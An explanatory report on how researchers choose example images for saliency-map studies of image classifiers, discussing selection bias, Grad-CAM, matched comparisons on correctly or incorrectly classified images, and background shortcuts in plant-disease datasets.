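# Choosing example images by whether models classify them correctly: selection bias in saliency-map studies

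## How explanation studies use and choose example images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "snow leopard". A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each region of the picture by how much it contributed to one of those outputs. Researchers usually print it as a layer of colour over the photograph, with red where the contribution was largest. (The term also has an older meaning in vision research, a prediction of where people will look.) Many papers on image classifiers contain a qualitative explanation study, in which researchers draw conclusions by looking at saliency maps for a few selected images. A test set may hold tens of thousands of images and a printed figure has room for a dozen or so, so researchers have to choose which to show. The procedure they use to choose, whether or not they state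 it, is the selection rule.

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) include a typical figure in their paper introducing CBAM, a small add-on that reweights the channels and positions inside a network's intermediate layers. The figure compares ResNet50, a standard classifier, with two modified versions, one using an earlier add-on called SE and the other using CBAM. It contains sixteen photographs, among them a tailed frog, an eel and a school bus, from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph comes with a heatmap for each network and each network's score for the correct class. From these, Woo, Park and colleagues conclude that the CBAM network's maps "cover the target object regions better than other methods", and that the network has therefore learned to use the information in those regions well.

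Woo and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sixteen photographs, an omission common in such papers, but the printed scores show that all three networks compared classify at least ten of them correctly. On those ten, each network gives the correct class a score above 0.5, which must be its highest because its scores over all classes sum to one. The scores are not enough to determine whether all three networks also classify the other six correctly. On two of those six, no network gives the correct class more than 0.36.

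The same paper also reports a user study, and explicitly states how its images were chosen. Woo and colleagues drew 50 images at random from those that both plain ResNet50 and the CBAM version classify correctly, and asked 25 respondents which network's highlighted region seemed more specific to the class. Respondents favoured CBAM in 667 of the 1,250 votes (53 percent), favoured the plain network in 288 and called the two equal in 295. The figure also shows an advantage for CBAM, but its size would be hard to guess from the figure alone.

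### How Grad-CAM makes a map

The heatmaps in that figure come from Grad-CAM, the best-known of the attribution methods, which are procedures that compute saliency maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves where in the image those things are. The grid is coarse by then, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks VGG and AlexNet.

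The user of Grad-CAM runs the image through the network and picks a target class $c$, the class whose score the map is to explain. Let $y^c$ be the raw score of that class, before the final step that turns raw scores into proportions, and let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per channel. With $A_u^k$ as the value in cell $u$ of the $k$-th feature map, the weight is

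$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_u^k}.$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −1 for "school bus". In a cell where the channels respond with 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the cell is highlighted. In a cell where they respond with 1 and 3, the sum is −2.5, and Grad-CAM sets it to zero because negative cells probably belong to another class. Finally, the user enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and lays it over the photograph.

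Rescaling stretches each map to its own range, so a map of weak contributions can look as vivid as a map of strong ones. This matters for any comparison between maps.

Researchers also choose which class a saliency map explains. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained one map for "tiger cat" that covers the cat and another for "boxer" that covers the dog. The true and predicted classes are the same for a correctly classified image, but for a misclassified image the researcher has to choose between them. Woo and colleagues always explained the score of the true class. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a study of eye scans, used the predicted class, so its maps of misclassified scans show the evidence for the wrong class.

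Other gradient-based methods carry the gradient back to the input pixels, which gives much finer detail. Perturbation-based methods cover or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the pixel-level gradient maps they tried look nearly the same for the cat and the dog. Maps made by covering patches closely resembled Grad-CAM's but took far more computation.

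Saliency methods provide no way to tell whether a given map is right. For example, the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* applies Grad-CAM to a photograph of a dog sitting by a book. The network's top class is "greyhound", but the map highlights only the area of the book. The method may have failed, or the network may have relied on something near the book. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, which is a large part of why they resort to looking at examples.

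### All-correct, all-wrong and mixed images

When a study compares several models, their answers divide the test set into three groups. All-correct images are those that every model classifies correctly, all-wrong images are those that every model misclassifies, and mixed images are those that only some models classify correctly. The table uses three invented models, each right on three of six images.

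| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C | Group with A and B only | Group with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | all-correct | all-correct |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | all-correct | mixed |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | mixed | mixed |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | mixed | mixed |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | all-wrong | mixed |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | all-wrong | all-wrong |

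With model A alone, three images are all-correct, three are all-wrong and none are mixed. Adding B leaves two images in each group, and adding C leaves one all-correct, one all-wrong and four mixed. In general, adding a model can shrink the all-correct and all-wrong groups but never enlarge them. An image stays in either group only if the new model's result matches the earlier ones, and a mixed image stays mixed however the new model classifies it.

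Whether an image belongs to a group therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the image. Image 2 drops out of the all-correct group only because model C joined, and two studies that both display all-correct images may be choosing from quite different pools. Group sizes also depend on what counts as correct. On the strict count, where the true class must come first, Woo and colleagues report error rates of 24.56 percent for ResNet50, 23.14 percent with SE and 22.66 percent with CBAM. All-correct images can then make up at most 75.4 percent of the validation set, the accuracy of the weakest network, and all-wrong images at most 22.7 percent. If no two networks ever erred on the same image, the all-correct share would fall to 29.6 percent and the all-wrong group would be empty. Researchers have to measure the actual sizes, which depend on how often the networks err on the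 same images. On the lenient count, where the true class need only be among the top five, at most 6.3 percent of images can be all-wrong.

A study of a single model has no mixed images, so each example is either a success or a failure. *Eigen-CAM* (2020), which proposes another attribution method, shows four images that the network VGG-16 classifies correctly and, in a separate figure, two that it misclassifies.

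### What a figure can support

Whether the selection rule matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If the conclusion is only that a method can produce a certain kind of map, one image is enough, however it was chosen. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026), for example, presents a Grad-CAM map for one correctly classified leaf only as an illustration, and explicitly does not treat it as an additional evaluation of the model.

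A claim that a method or model usually produces a certain kind of map is a claim about a proportion, so it depends heavily on how the examples were selected. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026), a study of a plant disease classifier, shows four correctly classified leaves in one figure. The heatmap falls on the visible lesion in all four, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the classifier's decisions rest on signs of disease. For misclassified leaves, however, the paper reports that the activation either spreads over the whole leaf or settles on a region that resembles the symptoms of something else. Those are also the classifier's decisions, so the general claim holds, at best, for the leaves it classifies correctly.

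The error in such a case is easy to write down. Suppose a classifier is right on a share $a$ of the test set, and its maps fall on the lesion for a share $p_1$ of the images it gets right and $p_0$ of those it gets wrong. A figure made only of correctly classified images suggests the rate $p_1$, while the rate over the whole test set is $a p_1 + (1-a)p_0$. The gap between the two is

$$(1-a)(p_1-p_0).$$

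With invented values of 80 percent for $a$, 95 percent for $p_1$ and 40 percent for $p_0$, a reader would infer a rate of 95 percent from the figure, but the true rate is 84 percent. The selection rule causes this gap, which is called selection bias. The gap disappears if the model is almost never wrong, or if its maps look the same whether it is right or wrong.

Selection bias can occur without any intent to mislead. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* displays four correctly classified and four misclassified scans, all from the first ten batches of the test set. The test set was sorted by disease, so all eight scans show the same one, labelled CNV. The paper reports this and limits its conclusions to CNV, which the rule permits. Cherry-picking is the narrower practice of choosing examples, after seeing the results, because they favour a conclusion.

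A claim that one model's maps differ from another's may concern a single picture or images in general. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) shows maps from two networks for the same picture. The pretrained network's map spreads over the upper face, while the map of the network trained from scratch concentrates near the eyes. As a statement about that picture, this needs no selection rule. The claim that CBAM's maps are better is meant to hold across images, so it depends on how the examples were chosen. Comparing models also adds a way for selection to mislead, because someone who has seen both sets of maps can pick the images on which the favoured model looks best, even if neither model's own maps are unusual. Nothing suggests that Woo and colleagues did this, and their user study supports the same conclusion as their figure, but a reader cannot rule it out from the figure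 alone.

*EfficientNet* (2019) uses saliency maps to compare networks enlarged in different ways from one baseline. It concludes that the network enlarged by the paper's own method tends to focus on more relevant regions and more object detail. The paper describes the images as "randomly picked" from the ImageNet validation set. Random selection addresses the concern about cherry-picking, but a handful of images still gives only a rough idea of where each network tends to focus.

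Even a well-founded comparison on ImageNet may not hold for other images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of defects on silicon wafers, a smaller ResNet with CBAM classified 95 to 96 percent of the test images correctly, but in the displayed samples its Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. This is a reason not to treat the sixteen photographs as evidence about CBAM in general. It does not refute the result of Woo and colleagues, because they used a different network and different data.

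### How often papers rely on examples

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, give the fullest count of how papers evaluate explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers published from 2014 to 2020 at twelve leading conferences in artificial intelligence and related fields for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and work that did not concern explanations of machine-learning models. Of the 361, 312 introduced a new explanation method. Among those 312, 33 percent evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 percent and a study with human users in 22 percent, and a paper could include both. The share relying on anecdotes alone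 fell over the period.

These figures cover explanations of every kind, including decision rules and text. Nauta and colleagues read only the main body of each paper, so they would have missed a test reported in an appendix. The quantitative evaluations often checked whether explanations agree with what people expect, rather than whether they reflect what the model does. More importantly for this report, the 312 papers are about explanation methods. The count excludes papers like that of Woo and colleagues, which proposes a classifier and uses heatmaps to argue for it, so it is little evidence of how such papers use their examples.

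No later review repeats Nauta's count using the same criteria. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, most of them from 2023 and 2024. In 56 percent of the papers, the researchers claimed to test whether their explanations are faithful to the model, and in 11 percent they claimed a user study. A manual check of 25 answers agreed with the language model 88 percent of the time. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask whether a paper relied on examples alone, so the remaining 44 percent is not comparable to Nauta's 33 percent. Human evidence is rarer outside the leading conferences. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which used a broad database search, puts the share at 0.7 percent.

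In applied fields, researchers still usually evaluate saliency maps by looking at them. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies and found four that measured the quality of their saliency maps. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection or comparison with anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation of the maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reviewed 61 studies and found eight with a quantitative evaluation and 27 with a qualitative one. Both samples are small and specialised, but they suggest that the decline in anecdotal evidence that Nauta and colleagues observed among inventors of explanation methods has not extended to many of the people who use them, whose arguments depend mostly on which images they choose.

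Researchers disagree about how to choose example images. Some show only images that every model classified correctly, so that differences between the models' maps do not merely reflect one model being right and another wrong. Others prefer images that every model misclassified, because explanations are most needed where models fail. A random sample can represent the test set, and an algorithm can search for images that represent it better than a small random sample would. Sceptics argue that examples prove nothing by themselves, however they are chosen, and can only suggest hypotheses to test by measurement. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether the choice changes what the heatmaps show, or how far apart $p_1$ and $p_0$ are in the notation above. The second is whether it changes what viewers conclude, since people might interpret almost any dozen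 heatmaps in the same way.

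## The case for showing images that every model classifies correctly

The main argument for showing only images that every model classifies correctly is that their saliency maps are easier to compare across models. Suppose network A correctly labels a photograph "school bus" and network B labels it "fire engine". If a researcher explains each network's own prediction, one map shows the evidence for a bus and the other for a fire engine, so the maps may differ even if both networks respond to much the same features. The researcher can instead explain "school bus" for both networks, but that class is A's top prediction and not B's. If B's map highlights the road, a reader cannot tell whether B usually relies on roads or did so only in this failure. When both networks classify the image correctly, both maps explain the same class, which is also each network's top prediction.

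Showing images that both networks classify correctly makes the comparison a matched one, like comparing two treatments in patients of the same age. A difference between the networks' saliency maps then cannot come from one network being right and the other wrong, so it is more likely to reflect what each network uses to classify the image.

Matching matters most when the networks differ in accuracy. Suppose A is right on 90 percent of images and B on 60 percent. Suppose also that each network's maps fall on the object for 90 percent of the images it gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. Over the whole test set, A's maps fall on the object 85 percent of the time and B's 70 percent. The gap is

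$$(a_A-a_B)(p_1-p_0) = 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15,$$

and all of it comes from the difference in accuracy. On all-correct images the two networks would both score about 90 percent, provided that nothing except correctness affects where the maps fall.

That proviso is a real weakness. Medical researchers match patients on traits they had before treatment, but whether an image is classified correctly depends on the models being compared. A weak network gets mostly easy images right, while a strong network also gets many harder ones right. Images that every model classifies correctly therefore tend to exclude those harder ones.

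### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, apply the rule to networks that differ greatly in accuracy. They took two standard ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each, meaning one trained to keep its answer when someone slightly changes the pixels to mislead it. The standard networks classify 68.9 and 75.6 percent of the ImageNet validation set correctly, and the adversarially trained ones 50.9 and 56.3 percent. They drew 1,735 images at random from those that all four networks classify correctly, and used them in every experiment. They give no reason for the rule, but the accuracies suggest one. On a plain random sample, the adversarially trained networks would be wrong on almost half of the images, and many differences between the maps could simply reflect whether each network was right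 or wrong.

A gradient map records how much the class score responds to each pixel. One experiment added random noise to each image and compared the gradient maps before and after. By rank correlation, the two maps were on average about 36 times more similar for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Another experiment tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image to make them cleaner. Smoothing made the ordinary ResNet's maps up to 1.4 times more similar to the unsmoothed maps of its adversarially trained counterpart, so a viewer could mistake two different networks for similar ones. Using only images that every network classifies correctly helps here, because it rules out disagreement about the class as the cause of the difference between the networks' unsmoothed maps.

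The rule also limits these results by excluding at least 32 percent of the images that the ordinary ResNet classifies correctly, since the weakest network is right on only 50.9 percent of the validation set.

The rule also does not determine which all-correct images to print. For one figure, Bansal and colleagues chose the two images with the largest difference in map stability between the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet. They say so in the caption and report averages over the whole set elsewhere, so the figure does not mislead. Without the caption, a reader who knew that every network classified both images correctly would still overestimate the typical difference.

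### The grid pointing game

Researchers who use the grid pointing game, a test of attribution methods, give a reason for selecting by correctness. Many localisation scores measure how much of a map falls inside a box drawn around the object, so they count highlighted background as an error even if the network relies on it. The grid pointing game avoids this by joining photographs of different classes into one picture and checking whether the map for each class falls on the right photograph, including its background.

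*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced the test with grids of three by three photographs. The researcher feeds the whole grid to the network, picks one of the classes in it as the target class, and computes a saliency map. Let $P_i$ be the total positive contribution that the map assigns to photograph $i$. In a grid of $m$ photographs, the localisation score for that photograph is its share of the positive contribution over the whole grid:

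$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_m}.$$

If the four photographs in a two-by-two grid receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive contribution and the first is the target, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built two-by-two grids of photographs for two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. They sampled the photographs at random from those that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence.

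Without such a filter, a method could score low because the network misclassified a photograph, not because the method is inaccurate. Suppose the grid contains a photograph of a lynx that the network, shown that photograph alone, takes for a house cat. The network finds little evidence for "lynx" anywhere in the grid, so an accurate map has little to highlight and its score is close to chance. The lynx can also lower the score for another photograph. If the grid contains a house cat as well, an accurate map for "house cat" highlights both animals and scores about 0.5. With the filter, each photograph holds strong evidence for its own class, and the network, shown it alone, gives all the other classes together at most 0.01 of its confidence. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks* gives the first of these reasons in a footnote, which says that a method can highlight a photograph specifically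 only if the network can classify it correctly on its own. Instead of using a fixed threshold, the paper takes the 250 or 500 photographs, depending on the dataset, with the highest scores for their true class.

Even a strict filter does not remove the problem entirely. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds, both of which the network classifies correctly when it sees them alone. In the grid, the map for the first dog's class also highlights the second dog, because the breeds share simple visual features that raise the score of either class. A low localisation score in this case may come from an accurate map. Rao and colleagues therefore devised a stricter version, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately, so that the other photographs cannot affect its score. (They also propose AggAtt, which averages maps over many grids for visual inspection.)

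The filter is similar to the all-correct rule but considers only one model at a time. Rao and colleagues applied it to VGG11 and ResNet18 separately, so each network had its own pool of photographs. That is enough for their main purpose of comparing attribution methods on the same network. A properly matched comparison between the two networks would use only photographs that passed the filter for both. Other researchers have adapted the test with looser rules. *DCBM* (2024), which uses it to check explanations built from visual concepts, describes the three companions of each test image only as randomly chosen images of other classes. If the network misclassifies some of those companions, the scores will partly reflect its mistakes.

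### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Showing only images that every model classifies correctly would be especially useful for comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Because the two designs process images so differently, researchers want to know whether they also rely on different evidence. Studies of this kind often mention that the displayed images are correctly classified, but few apply the rule throughout.

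*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) shows Grad-CAM++ maps of a tiger from several layers of a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, and states that both models classify the image correctly. Using the same image and attribution method for both models makes the figure a good example of a matched comparison. However, the accompanying measurements cover 18 images for the ResNet and 71 for the transformer, because each model's set contains the images it classified correctly under every condition. A difference between the two averages could therefore come from the models or from the images.

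*Deepfake Geography* (2025), a study of AI-generated satellite pictures, uses images that both models classify correctly to support a general claim that the convolutional network relies on fine texture and the transformer on the overall layout of the scene. The study examined ten correctly classified images for the convolutional network but only four for the transformer, so the two sets can share at most four. It also used Grad-CAM for one model and, for the other, a method based on attention, the weights that set how much each image patch draws on the others. This difference in method alone could make one map look concentrated and the other spread out. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* warns about such comparisons because the two kinds of map come from different mathematical quantities. For each class, that study's own figure shows the image that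 one reference network, a ResNet with CBAM, classified correctly with the highest confidence, but the other networks may have misclassified some of these images.

Using the same saliency method for transformers and ResNets helps, though it may not be enough. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Grad-CAM maps were much patchier for transformers than for ResNets, whose maps usually had one or two clusters. The study attributes this to how the two designs process images, so patchiness alone is poor evidence that a transformer relies on more parts of the scene.

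Some of these difficulties disappear when a researcher compares two versions of the same network. *How Well Do Vision Transformers (VTs) Transfer To The Non-Natural Image Domain?* (2022) shows maps for an artwork that every network correctly identifies as a picture. It compares off-the-shelf networks with networks retrained on art, and finds that the maps of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, change much more with retraining than those of the transformers. For ConvNeXt, the image, the answer and the method stay the same, so retraining is the obvious explanation for the change, although the evidence comes from a single artwork.

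### What the rule permits

Images that every model classifies correctly can support a claim about how the models' saliency maps differ when all the models are right. The strength of that support depends on how many of these images the researcher examined and how they chose them. These images do not support a claim about the models in general, because the maps may look different when a model is wrong.

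Images that every model classifies correctly are also a poor basis for explaining why one model is more accurate. The difference in accuracy between two models equals the share of images that only the first gets right minus the share that only the second gets right, because images that both get right cancel out. In the CBAM study by Woo and colleagues, the modified network was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than plain ResNet50, a net gain of 950 images on a validation set of 50,000. Their user study drew only on images that both networks classified correctly, so it included none of the images that produced the gain. Whatever makes CBAM's maps look more specific on those images may also help it classify more images correctly, but a researcher would have to test this on images that only one network classified correctly.

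A study of a single model can overreach in a similar way. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* infers from its figure of four correctly classified leaves that the classifier's decisions in general rest on signs of disease. Leaving the mistakes out of the figure makes little difference here, because the classifier is right on 99.53 percent of 17,572 validation images and makes only about 82 errors. Even if its maps fell on the lesion for every correct image and for no incorrect one, leaving out the errors would inflate the share of maps that appear to fall on the lesion by less than half a percentage point.

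The small number of examples is a more serious problem. If the maps fell on the lesion for only 70 percent of correctly classified leaves, four leaves drawn at random would all show this pattern about a quarter of the time. The paper gives no rule for choosing its four, so the chance of all four showing it may have been higher. Also, 12 of the 38 classes are healthy leaves, which have no lesion. The classifier must recognise those in some other way, and the four diseased leaves don't show how.

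The same inference appears in other fields. *Remote Sensing Image Classification Using Deep Ensemble Learning* (2026) concludes from a few heatmaps that its model uses the correct regions of aerial photographs, such as water for rivers and cars for car parks. It presents some of the model's mistakes separately, as error analysis.

### Correct answers that rest on the background

Critics of the rule can object that a model may classify an image correctly for the wrong reason. Two networks may both recognise a diseased leaf, one from the lesion and the other from the surface behind the leaf, and matching on correctness would treat them as equivalent.

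The plant images show that this concern is realistic. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each image in PlantVillage, a widely used collection of leaf photographs, to eight background pixels from the corners and the middles of the sides. A simple classifier trained on those pixels classified 49.0 percent of test images correctly, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. The pixels contain no trace of disease, so the classifier must have used differences in how the photographs were taken. For example, according to OpenML's *Meta-Album Plant Village Dataset (Extended)* (2022), leaves with corn common rust lie on black backgrounds and all the others lie on grey. PD36-C's training data very probably have the same flaw, because Papers with Code's *New Plant Diseases Dataset* (2022) describes them as an augmented version of an earlier dataset, and their 38 classes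 match PlantVillage's.

A heatmap that falls on the leaf is only partly reassuring. Noyan also trained a classifier on a single number, the blurriness of the leaf with the background removed, and it still reached 10.0 percent accuracy. The leaf pixels therefore contain traces of how the photograph was taken. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* notes more generally that a map can cover most of the object, and so score well on one common measure, while also covering much of the background.

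None of this proves that PD36-C uses the background, but that can be tested directly. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested a classifier for 15 PlantVillage classes on three versions of 3,109 images. It correctly classified 98.97 percent of the originals, 96.62 percent of the images with the background removed and 23.58 percent of those with the leaf removed, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing. They suspect that some of the remaining accuracy on backgrounds comes from the outline of the removed leaf. They had trained this network on altered backgrounds to reduce its reliance on the background, so the figures are weak evidence about PD36-C. The same test on PD36-C would show whether it needs the leaf, but a further test would be needed to show whether it uses the lesion or the rest of the leaf.

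Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that it does not assume the models reason alike. If both networks classify an image correctly but one map highlights the lesion and the other highlights the table, the matched comparison has revealed the kind of difference it is meant to reveal. The objection is much stronger against a researcher who treats correctness as evidence of sound reasoning. It also applies when all the models use the same shortcut, because their maps may then agree and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

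Incorrectly classified images do not always give a clue either. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) examined a convolutional network trained to detect a cornucopia, or horn of plenty, on coins. Its maps appeared to concentrate on the top right of the image, both when it correctly reported a cornucopia and when it reported one mistakenly. A reader could notice this repeated position from several correctly classified images. A researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can measure it, as *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) did for endoscopy images that contain a small inset from the equipment. In one type of map for a vision transformer, 23.9 percent of the total contribution fell on the inset, which covered 18.3 percent of the image.

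### Easy images

Another objection is that images every model classifies correctly are the easy ones, with large, centred objects, and that most models and methods produce similar maps for them. This is plausible because localisation scores have less room to differ when the object is large. If an object fills 60 percent of the image, a map spread evenly over the image already places 60 percent of its contribution on the object, so a perfect map scores only 40 points higher. If the object fills 10 percent, the gap is 90 points. A vague blob in the middle of the map also looks convincing when the object is centred.

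The evidence for the objection is indirect. Bansal and colleagues describe ImageNet images as centred on objects, but that is true of the whole dataset, so random selection would not avoid it. In the art study, most maps clustered in the centre of the image. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks* finds that its maps highlight roughly similar regions to those of the strongest competing methods. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes another attribution method, finds that three established methods generally cover the main object in one set of ImageNet examples, although a fourth often misses it. It also reports that its own method is not always the best in cluttered scenes. These findings suggest that clear, simple images hide some differences, but none of the studies compares all-correct images with the rest.

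Differences between models can still appear on easy images. The large gap in stability between ordinary and adversarially trained networks appeared on images that all four classified correctly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that model human judgments of whether images look authentic. It found only low to moderate agreement between maps from different architectures, and much higher agreement between maps from the same architecture. Agreement also varied widely from image to image, so a figure with a few examples could suggest either strong agreement or almost none.

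Showing only images that every model classifies correctly is arguably cautious, since a difference between saliency maps that appears even on easy images is probably substantial. This reasoning is often sound, but maps that look alike on these images may still differ on harder ones, where a network might rely on the background because the object is small or partly hidden. A difference found on easy images might also shrink or reverse on harder ones.

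The grid pointing game's design deals with part of the problem. Each photograph in a two-by-two grid occupies a quarter of the picture and none is in the centre, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25 however large the objects are. The photographs are still very easy for the network to classify. To test whether easier images change the maps, Nourelahi and colleagues compared random images with images that all the models classified correctly.

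## The case for showing images that no model classifies correctly

Researchers who prefer to show failures argue that people most need an explanation when a model is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues make this case at the start of the Grad-CAM paper. They argue that when a system is still weaker than people, explanations should identify how it fails, so that researchers know what to work on. Once it is as good as people, explanations should help users decide how far to trust it. They chose their own images to suit these two purposes, showing only images that both networks classified correctly in a user study of trust and using misclassified images in their failure analysis.

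Saliency maps of images that every model misclassifies might reveal a problem with the data or the task rather than with one architecture. If one network misclassifies a photograph and three others classify it correctly, the photograph evidently contains enough information, and the cause is probably in that network. If all four misclassify it, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a wrong label, an unclear photograph, overlapping classes or gaps in the training data.

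Images that every model misclassifies also match the models on correctness, but less closely than all-correct images do, because the models may predict different wrong classes. Saliency maps of each model's own prediction may then explain different classes, a problem that all-correct images avoid.

### Failure analysis in the Grad-CAM paper

In 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues analysed ImageNet images that a single network, VGG-16, had misclassified. For each image they made a map for the predicted class, which shows what supported the wrong answer, and one for the true class, which shows whether anything in the image supported the right one. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel-level map, because it shows detail and still distinguishes between classes.

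VGG-16 classified one photograph of a volcano as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" highlights the foreground and the map for "volcano" highlights the volcano, so Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the network had also located the volcano. In another photograph, the prediction "syringe" is hard to understand without the map for that class. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute all four errors in the figure partly to ambiguity between classes, and conclude more generally that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

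The four images show that some strange predictions have an understandable source, but not how many do. VGG-16 misclassifies 30.38 percent of the ImageNet validation set, about 15,190 images, and the paper gives no rule for choosing these four.

*Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes another attribution method, does give a rule for choosing the examples in its figure of VGG-16's mistakes. The rule excludes mistakes caused by a similar class, such as another breed of retriever, or by another object in the picture. In the two examples shown, the maps highlight something resembling a strawberry and something resembling a chainsaw. This selection is a sensible way to show that the method can reveal a hidden resemblance. But it leaves out two ordinary kinds of mistake, so readers cannot infer from the figure that hidden resemblances explain most of VGG-16's errors.

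### How the target class changes the story

A researcher who printed only the "sandbar" map could report that VGG-16 had failed to detect the volcano, and one who printed only the "volcano" map could report that it had succeeded, even though both maps come from the same network and photograph. The choice of target class alone can therefore decide whether a failure looks like attention to the wrong region or the wrong label for the right region.

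True-class maps need particular caution because they can highlight the object even when the network assigns its class almost no confidence. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a confidence above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" less than one part in a quadrillion. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the correct animals, and Selvaraju and colleagues present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust.

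The result also shows that a true-class map reveals little about the strength of the evidence. Because Grad-CAM rescales each map separately, a viewer cannot tell how that class compared with other classes. The "volcano" map shows that features around the volcano supported the class "volcano", but not that VGG-16 came close to choosing it. Printing the network's confidence in the true and predicted classes beside the maps would help.

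Predicted-class maps can mislead too, especially when the predicted class is the absence of something. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) describes Grad-CAM maps from a network that classifies breast scans. In correctly classified malignant cases, the maps highlighted areas next to visible lesions. In malignant cases that the network confidently classified as normal, the maps showed no relevant activation. If those maps explained the class "normal", this would be expected, since a tumour is not evidence of a normal breast. A map for "malignant" would be more useful, because it could show whether the network had responded to the tumour.

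### Maps of failures on ImageNet-A

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) counted how often the saliency maps of misclassified images miss the object. They drew 100 images at random from the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers trained on ImageNet usually get wrong. They computed Grad-CAM maps for ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network that classified only six of the 100 correctly. Judging by eye, they found that for about 70 percent of the other 94, the area highlighted for the predicted class did not overlap the object at all.

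In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the network classified a stingray as a volcano with 0.878 confidence, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the stingray's surroundings. In another, it classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as a park bench, apparently because of the bridge. Maps for the true class often highlighted the animal instead. The researchers concluded that distracting backgrounds were partly responsible for the network's poor performance.

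The random draw rules out cherry-picking from within ImageNet-A, but the collection itself consists of images chosen because a model failed on them. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another, leaving out groups such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house". They downloaded photographs of these classes and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either classifier was right on any crop or gave the true class more than 15 percent confidence. They then kept at most 15 images of each confusion, such as a lynx classified as a Persian cat, and chose clear photographs of a single class by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The classifiers' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they finally kept 80, about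 one in a thousand.

The 6 percent accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well ResNeXt-50 performs on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers are usually right on at least 90 percent of normal ImageNet images from the same 200 classes.

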